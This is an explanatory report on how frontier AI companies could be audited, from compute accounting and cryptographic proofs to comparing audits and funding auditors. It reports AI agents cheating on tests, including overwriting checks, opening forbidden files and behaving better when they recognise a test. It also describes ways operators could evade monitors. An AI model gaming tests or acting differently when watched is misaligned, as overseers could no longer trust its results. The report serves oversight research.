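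In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) expect double-blind evaluation to matter most for sensitive tests, such as cybersecurity tests or tests run by governments. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that keep both sides' data private.

Enclaves slow the computation by less than 5%. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is the human work of legal agreements and code review. Model size is also a problem. The Gemini test ran on one H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a model with a trillion parameters (learned numbers) would need at least 13 such chips to hold its weights, even at one byte per parameter. So the method works on a small commercial model but not yet on the largest ones. It also assumes that the chip's secret numbers stay secret and that the manufacturer doesn't help the cloud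 provider cheat.

### Counting the chips

An enclave can't show an auditor whether the company has another model elsewhere. *Compute accounting* can help by matching all the computing power the company had with the work it declared.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the basic formula for auditing a cloud provider's customers. The auditor multiplies each chip's top speed by its utilisation (the share of that speed actually achieved), the number of seconds it was active, and the number of chips. The figures come from job logs, billing records and usage data.

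A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available over 30 days. If it can't explain 5% of them, it could have used those 3.6 million chip-hours for hidden work. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation, that work could total about 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and efficient training uses about 20 tokens per parameter. By these estimates, the missing hours would be enough to train a model with about 210 billion parameters on about 4 trillion tokens.

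| Share unaccounted for | Missing chip-hours | Hidden operations | Size of model it could train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 million | 5 × 10²⁴ | 210 billion parameters |
| 1% | 720,000 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 93 billion parameters |
| 0.1% | 72,000 | 1 × 10²³ | 29 billion parameters |

Better accounting reduces the size of the largest model a company could hide, but less than proportionally. Cutting the unaccounted share from 5% to 0.1%, a fiftyfold reduction, makes that model only about seven times smaller, because a smaller model also needs less training text.

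Changing an existing model takes even less compute. Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly 0.006% of what this cluster can do in a month. A company could remove a model's safety training this way without leaving a noticeable gap in its compute accounts. Compute accounting can therefore help rule out a large secret training run, but not a dangerous change to an existing model.

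Even a 5% gap is hard to close. If the chips ran at 40% utilisation but the company recorded 38%, that error alone would account for the whole gap. Broken chips, idle time and failed jobs add to the uncertainty. Companies that rent from several cloud providers are harder to track, so the providers would have to share information.

Auditors could start doing this now with a cooperative company. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), cloud providers already collect the main figures. But the records come from those being audited, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to take claims about computing power largely on trust.

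### Checking the figures from outside

An auditor who doesn't trust the logs could take physical measurements. The auditor can't tell what the chips were doing from total electricity use alone, because climate simulations and other heavy computing also use a lot of electricity, as training does.

The pattern of power use is more informative. In a large training run, thousands of chips work through each step together before starting the next, which gives their power use a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that looks for this rhythm in the power readings for a whole data centre. On simulated data, it caught at least 96% of training runs passed off as ordinary use of a model, with a false alarm rate of 1%. It needed only two readings a second.

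They also tried eight ways of hiding the training. The only one that worked was making the amount of work vary wildly from step to step. In its strongest form, this hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the program still detected at least 87% of these runs over a full day. In small experiments, the operator also needed about two to four times as much computing to get an equally good model.

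In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of activity on real hardware with a sensor around a chip's power supply. A program that had learned only from permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the periods with forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the auditor records the "permitted" work, the program learns to treat training as normal and does not flag it.

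Both methods look for training where the operator claims to do none. A frontier company trains models openly all the time, so an auditor would have the harder task of telling a secret run from a declared one. So far, power monitoring has worked in simulations and on test hardware.

Another proposal is to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that calculates hashes of all this traffic and gives the auditor only the hashes. Later, the auditor picks some at random, and the company has to produce the matching data for a secure facility to check. A company could still train a secret model inside, but it would struggle to get the model out without leaving a record. The device has not been built, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could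 build a demonstration in a few months. The design assumes that someone guards the building against hidden cables and radios, and it does not cover chips in undeclared buildings, which infrared images can sometimes reveal by their heat.

### Proving how a model was trained

Compute accounting shows how much computing a declared training run used. *Proof of training* also checks whether the company described the run accurately, including the training data.

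The basic method is to repeat small parts of the training run. The company keeps a detailed record of the run, including checkpoints and the order of the data. An auditor picks a stretch between two checkpoints at random, repeats the training from the first and checks whether the result matches the second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes doing this in a data centre that both sides trust. It also suggests having individual chips save occasional snapshots of their share of the weights, which it estimated was one to five years away. Results never match exactly, even when everyone is honest, because of small numerical differences, so *OVIG* (2026) sets a tolerance based on experiments.

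*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to do this with much less computing overhead. The software fingerprints the model's weights before and after each training update and records the fingerprints, with a hash of the data, in a signed log. It also reruns a random sample of the updates. Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as without the software.

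Random reruns alone would catch large frauds but miss small ones. If the software reruns 1% of updates, a company that faked 500 of them would escape detection less than 1% of the time, but one that faked a single update would escape 99% of the time. Liu and Sharma designed the fingerprints to help catch these small frauds. A false update should either show up in the fingerprint or have to change a large number of weights, which makes it easier to catch.

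In the practical version, the program that signs the log runs on the company's own computers. Liu and Sharma scrambled its code and assume the company can't copy or alter it. This is a strong assumption for a frontier company with excellent engineers. The method also hasn't been tested on a model hundreds of times larger. Above all, proof of training covers only the runs a company declares, so an auditor still needs compute accounting to look for the others.

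### Random samples and whistleblowers

Auditors can already check ordinary records without new technology. Brundage and colleagues recommend sampling logs at random and comparing the company's private statements with its public ones. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one in every thousand records is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

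The auditor has to draw the sample from a complete list, because sampling can't find a job that the company deleted from its records before handing them over. Starting from a source that the safety team doesn't control is safer. For instance, an auditor could pick 200 jobs from the billing system and ask for the matching transcripts. A comparison like this exposed the missing transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation.

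Employees may know about things that appear in no record. In the example above, hiding 5% of the computing means using 5,000 chips for a month, and some engineers would probably notice. Brundage and colleagues want protected channels for staff to warn auditors. For AAL-4 audits, they also suggest paying people who reveal unaccounted-for computing power or theft.

A company could open such a channel now, whatever the size of its models. The channel works only if someone knows about the problem, recognises that it matters and feels safe enough to report it. The dismissals at OpenAI show why staff may hesitate. Rewards could also attract false reports, so the auditor would need enough access to investigate each report.

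### Is it still the same model?

A company can help later readers tell whether it has replaced the audited model by first making a *cryptographic commitment*, which in its simplest form is a hash of the weights. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but if the company changes even one of them, the new hash won't match. The company could commit to its filters, standing instructions to the model and list of permitted tools in the same way.

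Hashing is already feasible at frontier scale, since an ordinary server could hash a trillion-parameter model in about an hour or less. But even harmless changes to a model produce a completely different hash. For example, if a company compresses its model slightly to save money, the hash will no longer match, even though the model behaves almost the same.

A commitment also doesn't show which model is answering customers. A company could keep the audited weights, show that they still match the hash, and serve a different model. An enclave could solve this by attesting to the model it runs, but the company would have to serve its customers from enclaves. Otherwise, the auditor needs evidence from the answers customers receive.

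### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a company prove a statement about secret data without revealing anything else about the data. For example, the company could prove that a particular answer came from the model it committed to, while keeping the weights hidden.

The company first writes the model's whole calculation as a large set of equations. The checker then asks random questions about those equations, and the company's answers must be consistent with one another and with the commitment. For example, if the company claims that a billion numbers add up to a certain total, the checker can test the claim without adding them all up, in about 30 rounds that each halve the problem. The checker would almost certainly catch a company that cheated on even one number.

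Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less. Producing it takes far longer, because the proof has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation, and AI chips aren't designed for the exact arithmetic involved. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected these figures:

| What the company proves | Model size | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| It processed a 2,048-token prompt correctly | 13 billion parameters | 13 minutes |
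| It carried out one step of fine-tuning correctly | 3 to 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step |
| The model got a certain score on a 512-token test (main operations only) | 13 billion | 2 minutes |
| It generated an answer correctly | 270 million | 0.7 to 0.9 seconds per token |
| It generated an answer correctly (Attestable) | 31 billion | 0.02 seconds per token |

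The systems use different hardware and offer different levels of security, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, if the time in the first row grew in proportion to the model's size, proving that a trillion-parameter model had processed one prompt would take about 17 hours.

Older estimates for whole answers were even longer. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days, because the company would have to make a separate proof for each token. Newer systems prove the whole answer at once. The figure in the last row, which comes from the vendor Attestable, is by far the fastest. If that speed carries over to much larger models, it could be practical for companies to prove many of their answers. For now, zero-knowledge proofs work on test systems, and their use on the largest models is still theoretical.

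Auditors could use the same technique to check test results. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the company commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the questions, so it can't adjust the model to them. The company then proves what score the committed model gets. But the company sees the questions, so the auditor can't safely reuse them. The proof also doesn't cover how the company trained the model.

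A proof covers a version of the model whose numbers have been rounded to suit the equations, so an auditor has to check that this version behaves like the real one. Some faster methods give less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports one that takes about 6 milliseconds to commit to a calculation, compared with 388 seconds for a zero-knowledge proof of a 7-billion-parameter model's work, but the auditor has to assume that different models leave distinguishable traces in their internal calculations.

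### Recognising a model by its answers

Auditors can also look for characteristic patterns in a model's outputs through the customer interface. Language models asked for a random number give some numbers much more often than others, and these numbers differ from model to model.

Bruckner (2026) turned this into a test in *One Token Is Enough*, asking 165 models for random numbers, colours, animals and similar things in four languages. The 326,000 answers cost less than $35. To check a model, an auditor compares its answers with those from a copy known to be genuine. With the full set of questions, the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of impostors. With only about 120 questions, the error rate was 10.6%.

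An auditor who tested 100 unchanged models would therefore wrongly suspect about seven, so a mismatch is a reason to ask questions, not proof of fraud. But when Bruckner compared 34 pairs of services that claimed to offer the same model, the answers in ten pairs differed more than those of different models often do. One company's flagship product gave answers indistinguishable from those of a free Qwen model.

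The test works on commercial models today, but not on many of the most capable ones. Bruckner had to exclude models that always reason privately before answering, because the method depends on an immediate answer. The test also needs a trustworthy copy of the model for comparison. A customer may not have one, but an auditor could record how the model responds during the audit, when the real weights are available.

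### Alerts and certificates that lapse

An auditor can monitor a model for changes by tracking the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens, which are more sensitive than its answers. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) sends a model the single letter "x" and records these probabilities. They vary a little between requests, so the method compares averages over several requests. In tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, it could detect changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning.

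They then checked 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months and found dozens of likely changes. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks of one service would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with at least $146 for the older methods they tried. The main obstacle is access, since only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, return these probabilities. Auditors would already have the probabilities in an AAL-1 audit.

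An alert shows that something changed but not what, since new chips can trigger one just as a new model can. A dishonest company could also recognise the letter "x" as a test and send it to the old model. Auditors can make this harder by hiding varied questions among ordinary traffic.

The alerts become more useful if they can make a certificate lapse. To allow this, Brundage and colleagues want every certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it. Similarly, in aviation, an organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements has to apply for an amended approval. Certificates could also expire on a fixed date.

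Auditors would need different timetables for different parts of a company. They might review its safety culture once or twice a year, examine each major training run or release as it happens, and use software to monitor the public product continuously. Companies would tell auditors about planned changes in advance, so that a routine update didn't suspend a certificate for weeks.

For frontier AI, this is still a proposal. In a simple first version, an auditor could certify an assistant that has no web access, record the hash of its weights and the version of its filter, and set the certificate to expire in six months. If the company turned on web access in the second month, the certificate would lapse that day. The hash wouldn't reveal the change, and the probability check might not either, so the auditor would also need a live feed of the product's settings and would have to trust that the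 feed is accurate.

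## How can the results of different audits be compared?

A certificate is of little use if another auditor would have refused to issue it. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and each hires an auditor to check that its model isn't dangerously good at hacking. The first auditor allows one attempt at each exercise, with a limit of 1 million tokens, and fails any model that solves more than 20% of the exercises. The first company's model solves 15% and passes. The second auditor supplies better tools, allows five attempts of 10 million tokens each, and fails any model that solves more than 10%. The second company's model solves 40% and fails. The results differ only because the auditors used different tests and pass marks, but a customer would think the first model was safer.

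Tests of the same model can give very different results depending on the harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents difficult tasks along with an opportunity to cheat. In one task, an agent had to work out a photograph's location from visual clues, but a note in the image file led to the coordinates. It ran some of the models in two harnesses. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of runs on average in its maker's own harness and in 96.6% in a general-purpose one.

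The choice of tasks can reverse a ranking. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had almost the same overall cheating rate, 46% and 47%. But in a drawing competition Fable cheated 90% of the time and Astra never did, while in board games Fable cheated 2% of the time and Astra 25%. An auditor who tested only drawing would disagree with one who tested only board games about which model is more honest.

Changing a single sentence in the instructions can also change a test's results. In a chess test, researchers told GPT-6 Astra that the test measured its ability to beat the best chess programs, and it got help from a chess engine in 90% of its 20 games. When they changed that sentence to mention "other players" instead, the rate fell to 15%. They think the original wording set an impossible task, which left the agent unsure what the user expected. If they are right, the agent's confusion accounts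 for part of the 90% rate.

### What auditors need to fix or report

Auditors first need to agree on what they are testing. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, runs a working group on this with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The group distinguishes between tests of a model, a complete system, its safeguards, and how much AI improves people's performance. For example, a model might be able to explain how to make a pathogen, while a filter blocks every question about it. One auditor could then correctly report a dangerous ability while another correctly reports strong safeguards.

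To compare two results of the same kind, a reader needs to know:

- the exact version of the system
- which safeguards were on
- the harness, the tools and the wording of the instructions
- the elicitation budget, including the token limit and the number of attempts
- the number of runs, and how the auditor chose the tasks
- the scoring rule, and who or what applied it
- what the auditor could see besides the model's outputs
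- what the company redacted, and whether the redactions affect the conclusion

Published summaries often leave out details needed to compare audits. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists an "early snapshot" for the UK AI Security Institute alongside a "pre-deployment snapshot" for Apollo Research. Those labels don't show whether the two evaluators tested the same version of the model.

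Differences in scoring are easy to overlook but can change results greatly. METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules. Under that rule, the longest tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time would take a skilled person about 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that counting the rule-breaking attempts as successes made the figure roughly ten times higher.

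Evaluators also define cheating differently. Phan and colleagues count breaches of expectations that a sensible person would infer from the task, even if the attempt fails. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts actions that go outside the scope of the task or that the rules explicitly prohibit. It treats its figures as lower limits because its AI monitor may miss some cases. Stein, Brown and colleagues looked only at successful runs on a set of hacking exercises, and found that the agent had searched for published solutions or overwritten the tests in 16 of 464 runs (3.4%). *Every Model Cheats* (2026), which builds on that study, also counts failed attempts and probing of the test's infrastructure. An agent that searched for a solution, found nothing and failed the exercise would therefore raise the cheating rate only in the later study.

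NIST gives a similar warning about its own counts of cheating on several benchmarks. It reused old data, so the models and the number of attempts varied between benchmarks.

Even full reporting doesn't always make two results comparable. If one auditor allowed the model 1 million tokens and another allowed 10 million, a reader can see the difference but can't work out what the first model would have scored with the larger budget. The auditors could solve this by also running a small set of common tests under identical conditions. Examiners similarly put a few of the same questions in two versions of an exam to find out which version was harder.

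### What the existing frameworks standardise

AEF-1 covers the terms between an evaluator and a company. SecureBio helped write it, has adopted it, and has published principles that show how the terms work in practice. SecureBio asks for a model as close as possible to the one the company will release, and for another version without safety filters or safety training. It reports which version it used for each test. It chooses its own methods and takes no money that depends on the results. The company can ask SecureBio to remove confidential information from the report, but not unfavourable findings, and SecureBio tells readers whether the redactions affect its conclusions.

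Two evaluations that follow AEF-1 are easier to compare, because a reader knows what both evaluators could see and publish. But the evaluators could still use completely different tests. AEF-1 also doesn't bind the company when an evaluator adopts it. With Astra, for example, OpenAI gave SecureBio far less time than AEF-1 suggests.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* covers what companies publish about their own tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. A company can use it as a checklist when it explains what its tests measure, how it ran them and how the results affected its decisions. A company could meet the whole checklist with a weak test, but readers would be able to see its weakness.

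*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed et al., 2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM checklist. These reports were among the most detailed at the time. The comparison shows that outsiders can apply the checklist without a company's help. It isn't evidence that these companies use STREAM, because all three reports came out before STREAM did.

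BenchRisk rates the tests themselves. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines 26 popular benchmarks and lists 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead people, along with 196 remedies that make these failures less likely or less serious. A benchmark may be biased, vary too much by chance, leave out important situations, or produce results that people misread. For instance, a model may have memorised the answers to a public test, a risk that the test's designers could reduce by keeping some questions secret. A benchmark's BenchRisk score depends on how much risk remains after such remedies.

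McGregor works at AVERI, and some other contributors work at Google and Google DeepMind. Public evidence that auditors have used BenchRisk in real audits is hard to find.

Brundage and colleagues propose a report structure that would let readers compare two audits point by point. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for the auditor with the most lenient terms. Auditors could adopt the report structure immediately, but it doesn't specify which tests to run or what the pass mark should be.

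The international standards are more general. ISO/IEC TS 25058, from the two main international standards bodies, gives guidance on evaluating the quality of an AI system. According to the AI Standards Hub, it doesn't set metrics or thresholds because these depend on the system. Two auditors could therefore both follow it and reach the opposite verdicts in the hacking example. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI work. A company can be certified against it, but the certificate doesn't rank the company's models by risk.

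Companies and governments also disagree about how much detail evaluators should publish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* publishing the main findings and limitations of biology tests but sharing detailed methods only among trusted experts. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators openly document their metrics, datasets and procedures, except for details that would help someone cause harm. Under the industry proposal, trusted experts could compare two biology tests closely, but the public would mostly have to rely on their conclusions.

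### How often would two auditors agree?

One way to judge an audit method is to have two auditors apply it separately to the same company. The share of verdicts on which they agree can be misleading, because two auditors who pass almost everything will usually agree even if they are guessing. *Cohen's kappa*, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

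A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two auditors check the same 100 controls (safeguards and procedures, such as background checks on staff). Each passes 70, and their verdicts agree on 80. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass a control 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both would fail it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 58%, and Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

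That is much less impressive than 80%. Each auditor marked 30 controls as failed, but only 20 were the same. So a third of the problems in each auditor's report would be missing from the other's.

The result can be even worse when the rate of agreement is higher. If each auditor passes 95 of 100 controls and they agree on 92, chance agreement is 90.5% and κ is only about 0.16. Each auditor failed five controls, but they failed only one in common.

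The precision of the estimate also depends on the number of controls. With 100 controls, the 95% confidence interval around 0.52 runs from about 0.34 to 0.71. With 20, it runs from about 0.11 to 0.94, which is too wide to be of much use. A small pilot can therefore show where two auditors disagreed and why, but not how reliable the method is in general.

Auditors could raise κ, the measure of their agreement, by asking easier questions. They will nearly always agree on whether a company has a written security policy, but much less often on whether the policy would stop a thief. κ also counts every disagreement equally, so a dispute about a training certificate lowers it as much as one about access to the model weights. Auditors who publish κ should therefore also list their disagreements.

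Nobody appears to have published a measure of agreement (κ) between two full audits of the same frontier AI company. Few companies have let in even one auditor, and the pilots examined different questions. The nearest substitute is a pair of tests in which different organisations measured the same property of the same models.

### Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which rates models on 17 benchmarks. One of them measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The models faced the same scenarios, so the gap can't come from auditors choosing different tasks.

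Three of the models also appear in *CheatBench*:

| Model | Cheating rate, *CheatBench* | Cheating rate, Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

Opus 5.5 cheated far less than the other two models in both tests, but Grok cheated more than Gemini in one test and less in the other. A customer could reasonably rely on the large gap between Opus 5.5 and the other models and ignore the small gap between Grok and Gemini.

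The shared models also help in comparing results for different versions of a model. *CheatBench* gave GPT-6 Astra a rate of 47%, and Gray Swan gave the newer GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%. The model may have improved, or Gray Swan's test may give lower rates. For the three shared models, Gray Swan's rates were between 37% and 84% of those in *CheatBench*. At those ratios, Gray Swan would have measured between 17% and 40% for the older Astra, so the test alone probably doesn't explain the fall to 0.8%. However, this calculation relies on only three models, and OpenAI could have trained the newer model on situations much like Gray Swan's.

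Even the best cheating rate may be too high for some uses. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan wants a rate "very close to 0%" because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. At 0.8%, an agent with 1,000 such opportunities a day would cheat about eight times.

The tracker can't be used to rank whole companies. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did badly on cheating, but its Gemini 4 Argon did best on resisting prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material the model reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts only 2.3% of the time. Averaging such results into a single score for Google would hide both facts. The tracker also covers only models, not how a company monitors its internal agents, protects its weights or decides to release a model. An auditor who ranked companies by these scores would make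 the abstraction error that Brundage and colleagues warn about.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But it developed 12 of the 17 tests with Nvidia, as Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* notes, and it also rates Nvidia's models. The results show no obvious favouritism, since Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the model most vulnerable to prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time. Still, a developer that helps write a test knows more about it than its competitors do.

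### When models recognise the test

A uniform test is fair only if the models treat it in the same way. Suppose two models would each misbehave in 10% of real situations, but behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test. The first recognises 60% of tests, so it misbehaves in 4% of them. The second recognises only 10%, so it misbehaves in 9%. The first model looks more than twice as safe, although it is only better at recognising tests. Two auditors could both run the test correctly and agree on the wrong conclusion that the first model is safer.

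The evidence is mixed on how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. In Apollo Research's experiment with o3, adding thoughts about being tested made covert misbehaviour less common. Phan and colleagues found that agents cheated in 74.6% of the runs where they said they suspected a test of their honesty, and in 62.3% of the others. One agent, Claude Opus 5, wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs and then opened the file in its next action.

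The two findings can both be right. Apollo changed the model's thoughts and observed the effect, so it could identify a cause. Phan and colleagues only compared runs in which agents voiced suspicion with runs in which they didn't. An agent that explores more files may be more likely both to notice a trap and to use it, and agents can also suspect a test without writing it down. Their result therefore doesn't show that recognising a test makes no difference, and auditors still have to allow for models that behave better when they notice one.

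Hints in a test's instructions can also distort a comparison. Adding "Don't cheat!" lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on *CheatBench* from 47% to 3%, Claude Fable 5.1's from 46% to 13%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 75% to 59%. Astra and Fable looked about equally dishonest without the reminder, but Fable looked more than four times worse with it. An auditor who wants to know how agents behave in ordinary work should leave the reminder out, since few users include one.

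Auditors can vary a test to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. The Future of Life Institute reports that the UK institute validated some of its tests by removing or changing important features of the environment. If a model's good behaviour disappears when the auditor makes a scenario more realistic, the original score is weak evidence of how the model behaves outside tests. Reports should give the results for each version and how often the model's output or internal representations indicated that it was in a test, because a low cheating rate may only show that the model recognised the test.

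### Should the field adopt common standards now?

Supporters of early standards have a good case. Without shared criteria, a company can choose a lenient auditor, and readers can't tell whether a good result came from an easy test. Governments have started to work on shared criteria. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers guidance on evaluations from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the US, the UK and Japan. NIST has outlined a standard for testing AI and plans to submit a final draft to a private standards organisation, which could develop it into a voluntary standard.

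One objection to a common test is that companies and models will learn to pass it without becoming safer. This has already happened with ordinary benchmarks. *Every Model Cheats* describes an agent, built by Berkeley researchers, that scored 100% on a well-known coding test by adding code that made every check report a pass. Another study found that agents with internet access could find the correct answers online for about 3% of benchmark questions. If every auditor used the same public test, one trick or leak could spoil all their results.

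Standards can also go out of date. ISO/IEC TS 25058 came out in January 2024, and ISO/IEC (2024) already lists it as due for revision. Two years is a short time for an international standard to need revision, but companies released several generations of models in that time.

A third worry is that a standard that simply adopted common practice would make weak methods permanent. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 79% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed reduce safety to a pass or fail rate and ignore how serious each failure is. On such a test, a rude answer and working instructions for a weapon can count the same. NIST's *Outline* puts specific testing methods in an appendix, partly because some of them aren't mature, so NIST seems aware of this danger.

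These objections are much stronger against fixed tests than against fixed reporting. An auditor who has to state the token limit can still choose any limit and change it next year. The same is true of rules on access and redactions. So it makes sense to standardise reports and contracts now and wait longer before requiring particular tests. Government evaluators have doubts even about standardising reports, because evaluations vary so widely. UK AISI lists the flexibility of report templates among the unsettled questions. A short list of compulsory facts, such as the model version and the number of runs, would suit almost any evaluation, and evaluators could add the rest as needed.

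### Fixed goals with changing tests

Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which auditors follow a standard process but choose their own methods, and protect their criteria from gaming. The goal could stay the same while the tests change. For example, the goal might be that no AI agent can copy the model weights without staff finding out within an hour. One year the auditor might test this with agents that copy files directly, and the next year with agents that split the files up and hide them in ordinary traffic.

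NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation programme uses part of this approach. It uses hidden data and the same metrics and scoring to test all the models that developers submit (NIST, 2026). According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), developers will be able to see how other models did on the same data, and NIST will publish the results. The programme is voluntary and starts with only three tasks, so it can't yet show whether the approach works for dangerous abilities or for whole companies.

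SecureBio protects its tests differently, by keeping some tasks that it never shares. It regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on its other tasks. If a model does much better on the shared tasks, it may have trained on them. SecureBio also gives companies only overall scores, so they can't tell which questions to work on.

Changing the tests makes it harder to follow progress over time. Suppose last year's model solved 30% of last year's hacking exercises, and this year's model solves 45% of the new ones. If last year's model solves 40% of the new exercises, only about 5 of the 15 points come from a better model, and the rest come from easier exercises. Auditors can run the old model on the new exercises only if the company keeps it available and pays for the extra runs.

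Two auditors can also turn the same goal into tests of very different difficulty and so reach opposite verdicts, as in the hacking example. Giving auditors some common tasks and occasionally running a second audit with a published κ would each reveal the mismatch. Both add to the cost, and whoever keeps the common tasks secret would have a lot of power over the results. Outsiders would need a way to check the quality of those tasks without seeing them, perhaps a BenchRisk rating from someone who works for neither the company nor the auditor.

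## Who will pay for audits, and who will do them?

A company that pays for its own audit usually picks the auditor, and it can pick a different one the next year. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also earning millions of dollars in consulting fees from it. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them rather than upset a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001, and thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, use the case to argue that auditors shouldn't depend financially on the companies they audit.

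A similar conflict already exists in frontier AI. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company. NPR points out that Accenture also has a deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, and that neither company's press release mentioned the conflict. Accenture may still do honest work, but a critical finding could hurt sales of a product it promotes.

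### Five ways to pay

| Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Who can withdraw the money | How the money grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Usually the company | The company | With the number of companies that want audits |
| A pooled industry fund | The fund | Any member, if the fund is voluntary | With the companies' spending on AI |
| Government | A public agency | The legislature | Only when the legislature votes for more |
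| Insurers | The insurer, or the company from a list the insurer accepts | The insurer | With the number and size of policies |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator or its donors | The donors | With the generosity of a few donors |

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading AI company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a pooled fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would choose and pay the auditors, so a company couldn't reward an auditor for being lenient. With capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, about as much as a large US company pays for its financial audit.

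If six companies paid amounts in that range, the fund would have $60 million to $300 million a year. At AVERI's planned cost per person, that would pay for about 130 to 650 people. Probably only a few hundred people worldwide do this work full-time, so the fund could have money for more auditors than it can find.

The proposal has two weaknesses. A company that rents its chips has little capital spending, so it would pay much less than one that builds its own data centres. A company could also leave a voluntary fund if it disliked its auditor's findings. A compulsory levy would prevent that. In the US, a levy on listed companies already provides most of the funding for the board that oversees the country's accountants.

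If the government pays for audits, auditors don't need money from the companies they audit, but their funding depends on politics. A draft House bill from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year until 2029 for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Funding also doesn't guarantee access to the models. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes an order under which the government asks companies to let it test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. An earlier version allowed 90 days, and companies could refuse under both versions.

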